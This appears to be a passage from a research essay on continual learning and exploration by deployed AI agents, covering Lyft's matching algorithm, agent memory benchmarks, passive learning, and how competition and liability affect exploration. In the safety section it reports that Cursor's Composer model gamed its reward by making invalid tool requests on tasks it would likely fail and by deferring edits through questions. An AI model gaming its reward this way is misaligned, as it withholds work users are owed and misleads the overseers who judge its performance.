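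In the control hours, Lyft used its existing algorithm, which did not estimate future earnings this way. The $30 million therefore combines the benefits of estimating future earnings and of updating those estimates in real time. Earlier systems at other companies learned such estimates from historical records and left them unchanged for about a week. Comparing Lyft's new algorithm with a version that did the same would have isolated the benefit of continual learning. The New Year's Eve data show that the estimates moved in the right direction, but not how much money Lyft made from updating them. Behdin and colleagues credit the gains to online adaptation, which is more than the experiment can support.

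Azagirre and colleagues describe no deliberate exploration. The algorithm chooses the matches that look best under its current estimates, so it is close to a greedy agent. Passengers do much of the exploring for it by asking to go all over the city at all hours, much as varied circumstances did for the greedy agents of Bastani and colleagues. Waiting drivers also provide data, and the algorithm shares information between neighbouring places, so a street with few trips doesn't keep an outdated value indefinitely. Lyft's result is good evidence that a greedy learner can be commercially valuable when its customers supply the variety.

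### Retraining and correction by people

Periodic retraining can achieve much the same thing as continual learning. Suppose an agent's score falls steadily by 2 points a month after each training. Retraining every month loses 1 point on average, and retraining every week loses about a quarter of a point, so updating every five hours instead of every week could gain at most that quarter point. Periodic retraining works much less well against short disruptions, because a weekly update could miss New Year's Eve altogether.

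Behdin and colleagues concede that retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the agent to what people notice. But their own example, Cursor's system, is in effect very frequent retraining, because each model serves users with fixed weights until the next release.

Developers can also improve an agent from records of its work. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a tool, still in preview in November 2026, that combines these records with experts' comments and test results. The tool then proposes and ranks changes to the agent's instructions, skills or underlying model. Since the records cover only what the agent did, experts can add what it should have done. In the hospital, if a porter writes "the lift has been fixed", the robot doesn't need to try the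 lift to find out.

An automatic grader can serve a similar purpose. GitHub refined the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rates the quality of suggestions. This let the model learn from suggestions that no user had seen. The method works only as long as the grader's ratings match what users want.

### Memory instead of new weights

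A frozen language model can also write down what it learns. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a store of tested instructions that grew as it repaired programs. When the agent used the same memory for every kind of task, advice from one kind sometimes hurt its work on another. Keeping a separate memory for each kind raised its average score by 0.063, which put it 0.055 above an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory had therefore been slightly worse than no new learning.

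Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this kind of learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test an agent's memory and its ability to combine earlier lessons. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents series of tasks in six fields, each with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and the table names change halfway through.

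They run each agent twice, with and without its earlier experience, and calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given its full history, had a gain of 25.4%. Dedicated memory systems did worse, and one gained only 8.6% although it cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

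These models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so the scores may already be out of date. But *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark that tested eleven frontier model variants with frozen weights, still describes continual learning as a key challenge.

An agent can also explore less as it gains experience, even when its weights stay fixed. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 coding tasks in one session, with their conversation and notes carried over. All three models inspected 24–32% fewer files than when they started each task afresh. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy on average over the coding and office-assistant tasks, so they mostly didn't need to look again. DeepSeek v4 Pro, however, lost 5.9 percentage points.

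In the assistant tasks, one agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the script was reused in later tasks with the limit still in place. Scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may have led to worse scripts.

Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model on series of tasks, rewarding its work on each task for both its own result and the results of later tasks. On coding tasks unlike those in training, the model lost 6.0 points from working in one long session, compared with 21.9 for a model trained on single tasks. It also used more than twice as many turns to run tests. This supports Byrnes's view that an agent can learn to check things because checking increases its reward, provided the reward includes the later benefits.

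### Letting other copies explore

A developer could also let a few copies of an agent explore, then pass what they learn to the copies that serve customers. Gwern suggested something similar for robots, and the greedy video ranker trained on exploration data did well. But an agent may struggle to learn from another agent's experience.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design on Atari games. In each pair, the active network chose the moves, while the passive one trained on the same data in the same order but played only when the researchers tested it. The passive networks generally did much worse than the active ones.

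In a harsher version, the researchers trained one network partway and made an identical copy. They froze the original and let it keep playing, while the copy trained on the original's games. The copy started as a strong player but quickly got worse in all except the easiest games.

The cause seems to be that some actions rarely appear in the data. Suppose the hospital's ramp is worth 8 points and its lift 5. An active robot mostly uses the ramp, so a passive network sees few lift trips and may rate the lift at 9. An active robot with the same estimate would take the lift, earn 5 points and correct the error. The passive network can't do this because it doesn't choose the actions. Ostrovski and colleagues explain that acting on an estimate corrects it when it is too high, but exploration is needed when it is too low. The passive networks therefore did worse partly because they couldn't act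 on their own estimates.

The gap shrank when the active network made more random moves. It also shrank when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. Training the passive network to imitate its partner's outputs closed the gap in only some games. The experiments used fairly small game-playing networks, so the gap could be smaller in a large model or with data from a varied fleet.

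Byrnes's proposal is meant to leave the deployed agent without a taste for novelty. If the exploring copies have a curiosity reward, however, some ways of passing their knowledge to that agent could pass on the taste too.

| How the deployed agent learns from a curious explorer | Problem of passive learning | Risk of inheriting a taste for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the explorer's weights | none | high |
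| It imitates the explorer's choices | reduced | probably substantial |
| It trains only on the explorer's data, with its own reward | severe in the Atari tests | lower |
| It trains on a mixture of that data and its own | reduced or absent | lower |

The mixture looks best, but it requires the deployed agent to keep supplying data and receiving updates. Copying the explorers' weights is much less of a problem if they use random trials or a value-of-information calculation instead of a curiosity reward.

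### The safety objection

Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy does not stay safe in a changing world, because it either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They are answering the objection that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release and list the ways it fails. They also suggest that a learning agent could adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt.

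The reply shows that freezing an agent has risks, but not that they are larger than the risks of learning. An agent also can't learn about a new law from users' reactions, so somebody would still have to change the reward. And the argument depends on a reward that the developer can trust, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner in a home gets only occasional feedback, and an agent with a failing sensor can learn the wrong thing, much as deafness ruined the songs of finches that could still learn.

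Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit its reward in a live product. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

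Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want their work done will object. That helps with faults users can see, but not when a product pleases its users in a way that harms them or someone else.

Some of the risk is organizational. Uber says online reinforcement learning is challenging in its business because its decisions affect people and its algorithms must be stable. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's system, explains that an algorithm that changes itself also makes other teams' experiments harder to interpret. A pricing team that tests a new fare while the matching algorithm is changing can't easily tell which one caused the result.

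Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to. Cursor also tests every version before release, which gives developers another check, though they have hours for it instead of months. Byrnes's agent would need similar safeguards even without its curiosity reward, because it could still learn something its developers never intended from its other rewards.

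## Whether competition rewards the agent that explores

A developer that stops its agent from exploring, for safety or any other reason, still has to sell the agent against others. The argument that competition will make developers keep exploration on has four premises:

1. An agent that stops exploring becomes noticeably less capable.
2. Customers notice, or rivals do and use it to win them over.
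3. A developer whose agent explores gains more from its discoveries than it loses on failed experiments.
4. There is no cheaper way to get the same information.

How much capability an agent loses by not exploring varies widely between settings, and customers may not notice the loss even when it is real. A hospital whose robots ignore the repaired lift would learn of the faster route only by comparing itself with another hospital. The developer's own A/B tests can also hide the benefit of exploring. Failed experiments are much easier to see because they affect a particular person.

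### When customers leave before exploration pays

In *Competing Bandits*, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) began the study of markets where a firm learns only from the customers it attracts. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) restate the proofs in a longer paper with the same main title and add simulations. In their model, two firms face the same bandit problem, with fixed payoffs. Customers arrive one at a time and choose a firm, the firm picks an option for them, and only that firm sees the result. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm in advance and wants as many customers as possible. Prices play no part, as with free services funded by advertising.

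In the proofs, customers know both firms' algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not how earlier customers fared. They choose the firm they expect to serve them better.

In the coin example of Kumar and colleagues, heads can stand for a satisfied customer. The greedy firm always tosses coin 1, which lands heads 80% of the time. The exploring firm tosses coin 2, which lands either always heads or always tails, for its first customer, then uses the better coin for everyone else. Its first customer has a 50% chance of being satisfied, and later customers have a 90% chance on average (100% if coin 2 always lands heads, 80% if it always lands tails).

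The first person compares 50% with 80% and goes to the greedy firm. The exploring firm has still learned nothing, so the next person makes the same comparison and choice. The exploring firm never gets a customer, although it would have been the better firm from its second customer on.

In the model, if customers always choose the firm that looks better, and pick at random when the two look equal, any firm that departs from the greedy algorithm loses every later customer to a rival that sticks to it. Both firms therefore choose the greedy algorithm.

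Some careless customers are enough to change this. Suppose 10% of customers pick a firm at random, so that the exploring firm has a 5% chance of getting each customer even while it looks worse. By the time the 29th arrives, it has probably had its one trial, and the expected satisfaction of its next customer is

0.9 − 0.4 × 0.95^28 = 0.805

This is more than 0.8, so everyone who chooses deliberately now goes to the exploring firm. Aridor and colleagues show more generally that a sufficiently better algorithm attracts all the deliberate customers after a learning period of fixed length. But a rival can beat an exploring firm by copying its algorithm and occasionally taking the greedy option instead. Although the copy learns more slowly, customers expect slightly better service from it as soon as the experiments begin.

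If customers' choices shift gradually with quality, firms with better algorithms attract more customers under weaker assumptions, though by a smaller margin. If customers ignore quality, a firm that only wants more customers has no reason to explore. Firms therefore have the most incentive to explore when competition is moderate. The journal version, *Competing Bandits* (2025), also concludes that weaker competition encourages better exploration and leaves users better off.

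### A head start

In the simulations, customers see each firm's average result over its last 100 customers and choose the firm with the higher average. There are ten options and 2,000 customers. The table gives the share of customers won by a firm using Thompson sampling against a greedy firm. The columns differ in how many customers each firm had served before the competition began.

| Payoffs of the ten options | 20 earlier customers | 250 earlier customers | 500 earlier customers |
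|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good and very bad ones | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With little earlier experience, the exploring firm loses in the first two settings because it tries bad options while its reputation is forming. In the third setting, no option is very bad, so experimenting does the firm little harm.

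A firm that fell behind early often never recovered. In the first setting with 20 earlier customers, one firm got all 2,000 customers in at least half of the runs. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", in which a firm with fewer customers learns less, falls further behind and loses more customers. When 10% of customers chose at random, the exploring firm's share in this setting rose from 43% after 2,000 customers to 76% after 10,000. Without these random choices, its share stayed at about 30%.

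An incumbent that serves the first 200 customers alone can make its mistakes before customers have an alternative. In the same setting, an incumbent with this head start kept 88% of later customers against a greedy newcomer if it used Thompson sampling, and 70% if it was greedy. Against an exploring incumbent, the newcomer did best by being greedy, winning 12% of customers, compared with 0.3% if it also explored.

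Most of the exploring incumbent's advantage came from its data. The greedy newcomer won 15% when the simulation erased the incumbent's early reputation but kept its data, and 34% when the simulation erased the data but kept the reputation.

So competition can push a market leader to explore and its challengers to be greedy. It also rewards exploration before release. A developer that can let its agent make mistakes in a simulator, or on its own staff, gets much of the benefit of those 200 captive customers. That weakens the case that the agent needs to explore after deployment, except to learn what a simulator can't reveal or what changes later.

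*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* reaches a similar conclusion for services that recommend content to people who use several of them. Competing firms exploit what they already know more than a monopolist does. When users are impatient, competition also reduces the benefit of developing an algorithm that optimizes beyond the next recommendation.

### A mature product in a changing world

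These simulated firms are young and their options never change. Aridor and colleagues leave competition between mature firms in a changing world to later research, but the earlier example of options A and B suggests how such competition might turn out. If B has a 1% chance of switching at each step, a firm that retries B every 14 steps after a failure averages 0.715 in the long run, while a rival that has settled on A averages 0.5.

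But while B is bad, the exploring firm fails once every 14 steps and averages 0.464. If customers look only at recent results and leave over a difference of 0.036, they will all go to the rival, even if the exploring firm has a good long-run average. The exploring firm then has nobody to try B on, so it can't find out when B recovers.

Real customers are usually less fickle. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) describes customers who often default to a familiar platform and only sometimes compare quality. A hospital that has spent a year fitting a fleet of robots into its routines won't replace them over a few slow trips. Such loyalty gives an exploring firm time to recover its losses, but it also protects the greedy rival, whose customers are slow to leave too.

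Size helps more clearly, because a firm with many customers can try B on one in a thousand of them. Its average then falls by at most 0.0005, and a single success improves the service for everyone. A small firm has to expose a larger share of its customers to learn the same thing. The premise that exploration gains more than it loses is therefore most plausible for large developers whose agents face similar conditions everywhere, and less plausible for small developers or where each site has to learn its own corridors.

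### Copying what others discover

An agent also gains less from exploring if rivals can watch and copy the results. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses this with examples such as oil companies deciding whether to drill in a new area. Each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either good for everyone, producing occasional successes, or bad for everyone, producing none. Everyone sees every result, so each year without a success lowers the players' shared estimate of the probability p that the risky option is good.

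If N players cooperate, they should give up when p falls to

p(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. Self-interested players who all follow the same strategy stop exploring at p(1), however many of them there are.

Suppose there are ten companies. The safe option earns 1 a year, and a good risky option averages 2. A good option produces one success for every ten years a company spends on it, and the companies discount the future at 10% a year, so μ is 1. They start with p at 50%.

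| | Cooperating | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate p at which they give up | 8% | 33% |
| Total testing before they give up | 24 company-years | 6.9 company-years |
| Chance of missing a good option | 9% | 50% |

Ten companies together would do 6.9 company-years of testing, the same as one company alone, because each would rather earn the safe payoff and let another do the testing.

Other assumptions give less pessimistic results. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, find an opposing effect: a player experiments more now because good news will lead others to experiment later, producing results the player can also use. This can't happen in the model of Keller and colleagues, because the first success settles the question. Even in that model, players who take turns testing in smaller and smaller doses can do almost as much testing in total as cooperating players,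 though more slowly. Hörner et al. (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, show that players can reach fully efficient outcomes in a related class of games if payoffs also fluctuate continuously and strategies can depend on more than players' current beliefs.

For AI agents, free-riding should discourage the search for general product ideas more than it discourages learning about a particular customer. A rival can copy a popular new feature after seeing it once, but it can't copy Cursor's private record of how programmers reacted to millions of suggestions. The knowledge that one hospital has repaired its lift is useless anywhere else.

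The customer may even want such learning. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* points out that people are reluctant to explore for others but may do so to improve their own later decisions. A hospital that will use the same robots for five years bears any losses from a trial of the lift but also benefits from it, so it might allow trials even if the developer had no commercial reason to push for them.

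### When rivalry encourages exploration

Rivalry can make exploration more attractive when players share a limited resource, unlike in the drilling model, where they don't take anything from each other. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates two foraging animals that start at a known food source worth 1 per step. Neither animal knows about a richer source some distance away, and there is no food on the way to it. They split the food when they are at the same source. Each has a fixed exploration rate, the chance that it moves at random instead of towards the best source it has found.

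If its rival stays at the known food source, an animal that also stays gets only half of the food, so it has less to lose by leaving. To justify exploring, the distant source needs to be only half as rich as it would need to be for a lone animal. A developer in a crowded market has a similar incentive to look for tasks that nobody else's agent can do.

But the pair can explore too much. When the distant source is four steps away and worth 2.1, two exploring animals collect 9,357 between them, while a pair with one explorer collects 11,082. Neither of the two explorers can gain by changing only its own exploration rate. When the animals adjusted their rates a little at a time, 83% of starting points led to both exploring. If the distant source is further away or worth less, both may stay at home when it would be better for one to go.

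The problem in the first case disappears if the animal that finds the distant source signals its discovery. The best strategy is then for both to explore until one finds it, and for the other to stay with the known food from then on. Together they collect 11,362. Visible discoveries help here, but in the drilling model they give everyone a reason to wait.

A market in which only the best product sells also rewards exploration for the variance it adds to performance. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models competition for first place. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, variance matters more to competitive advantage as the number of competitors grows, until average performance becomes irrelevant.

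Suppose steady firms all make products that score about 100, and chance decides which of them comes first. An exploring firm makes a product that scores 110 with a probability of 30% and 80 otherwise, an average of 89. It comes first 30% of the time, however many steady rivals it has. A steady firm in its place would come first 50% of the time against one rival, but only 10% of the time against nine. Exploring therefore gives a firm a better chance of coming first when there are at least four firms in total.

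This conflicts with the competing-bandits result because the two models reward firms at different times. A firm in March's kind of contest can fail privately, and the market rewards it only if it comes first, while customers in the competing-bandits model see every failure and leave.

A firm can explore without having its deployed agents do so. A developer can try ten designs in the laboratory and sell the best one as a greedy agent with frozen weights. Competition for first place is therefore a strong reason to do research, but a much weaker reason to let a robot experiment in a hospital.

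### Why faster change can favour exploring less

People often argue that a firm should explore more when its environment changes. *Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) tested this with simulated organizations that chose among ten options in each of 500 periods. Each period had a fixed chance of a shock that redrew about half of the payoffs. The best amount of exploration increased as this chance rose from zero to about 1%, then fell as the chance rose further, towards 32%.

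The reason is again that frequent shocks make new knowledge go out of date before its benefits can justify the exploration needed to gain it. The result held when organizations that did badly relative to others were more likely to fail, so competition didn't force them to explore more as shocks became more frequent.

The organizations also explored more without changing their strategy. When the chance of a shock was 8%, the variance in their ratings of the ten options was almost a third lower than in a stable world. They chose among options according to those ratings, so they switched more often. An agent that picks actions in a similar way might not need any adjustment to explore more when its surroundings become less stable.

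The direction of change matters too. More exploration was best when shocks tended to improve the options. An organization that mostly repeats its favourite option sees its results improve and credits that option, so it overlooks that the alternatives have improved too. A hospital robot could make this mistake during a renovation that speeds up every lift and corridor.

These organizations average all their past results, including those from before a shock, which makes them slow to detect changes. An agent that gives old data less weight would learn more from each new trial, so exploration would probably stay worthwhile at higher rates of change.

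Posen and Levinthal illustrate the argument with two carmakers. After oil prices rose from 2007, General Motors moved resources into the electric Volt, while Ford focused more on refining its existing engines and models. Oil prices had fallen by the time the Volt went on sale in 2010. Two companies are too few to prove much, and Posen and Levinthal accept that later fuel prices could have made the investment worthwhile. But the example shows how a company can respond correctly to a change and still finish after conditions have changed again.

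### Demand for agents that learn, and liability for their mistakes

The gains that Cursor and Lyft report suggest a market for agents that keep learning, but neither company's figures isolate the value of exploring. The figures are better evidence that competition pushes companies to keep updating an agent than that it pushes them to keep the agent exploring.

Liability, however, discourages exploration. Suppose one in 10,000 trials of an unfamiliar route delays an urgent medicine and leads to a $1 million claim. Each trial then has an expected cost of $100, far more than a few minutes of a robot's time are worth. The same trial with an empty robot might cost almost nothing. A developer that has to pay for such accidents will therefore want its agents to explore where failure costs little, or to let people explore for them.

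A firm that stops its agents from experimenting on patients may lose customers to a firm that doesn't. A safety rule that applies to every developer would remove that disadvantage, although hospitals may still get slower robots.

### Pressure to explore and pressure to stay curious

Even where competition rewards exploration, developers don't necessarily have to keep a curiosity reward switched on. Customers pay for what an agent achieves and can't see which reward led it to investigate. The agents in these models of competition all explore without a curiosity reward. They do so through random choices, by sampling from their own uncertainty, or because they calculate that the information is worth having.

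Competition could even favour removing the curiosity reward. Suppose two agents learn equally useful things, but one spends 5% of its time on surprises that never help anyone and the other spends 1%. The second does about 4% more work, so a customer comparing them would prefer it. This supports Byrnes's expectation that switching curiosity off should eventually improve capability. A developer that shares this expectation has a commercial reason to switch curiosity off, as Byrnes recommends for safety.

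That reason no longer holds if instrumental exploration is unreliable, for example because the agent gradually loses the habit during routine work, as Galozy's results suggest it could. The developer would then have to test the agent regularly and retrain it when necessary, add some other source of variation, or send people or separate copies to explore. If each of these options cost more than the time a curious agent wastes, leaving the curiosity reward on would be cheapest.

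Uncertainty about when to remove the reward could have the same effect. Removing it too early could make the product visibly worse, while removing it too late might cause only a small inefficiency and a safety risk that customers don't notice. A developer under commercial pressure would then tend to wait too long.
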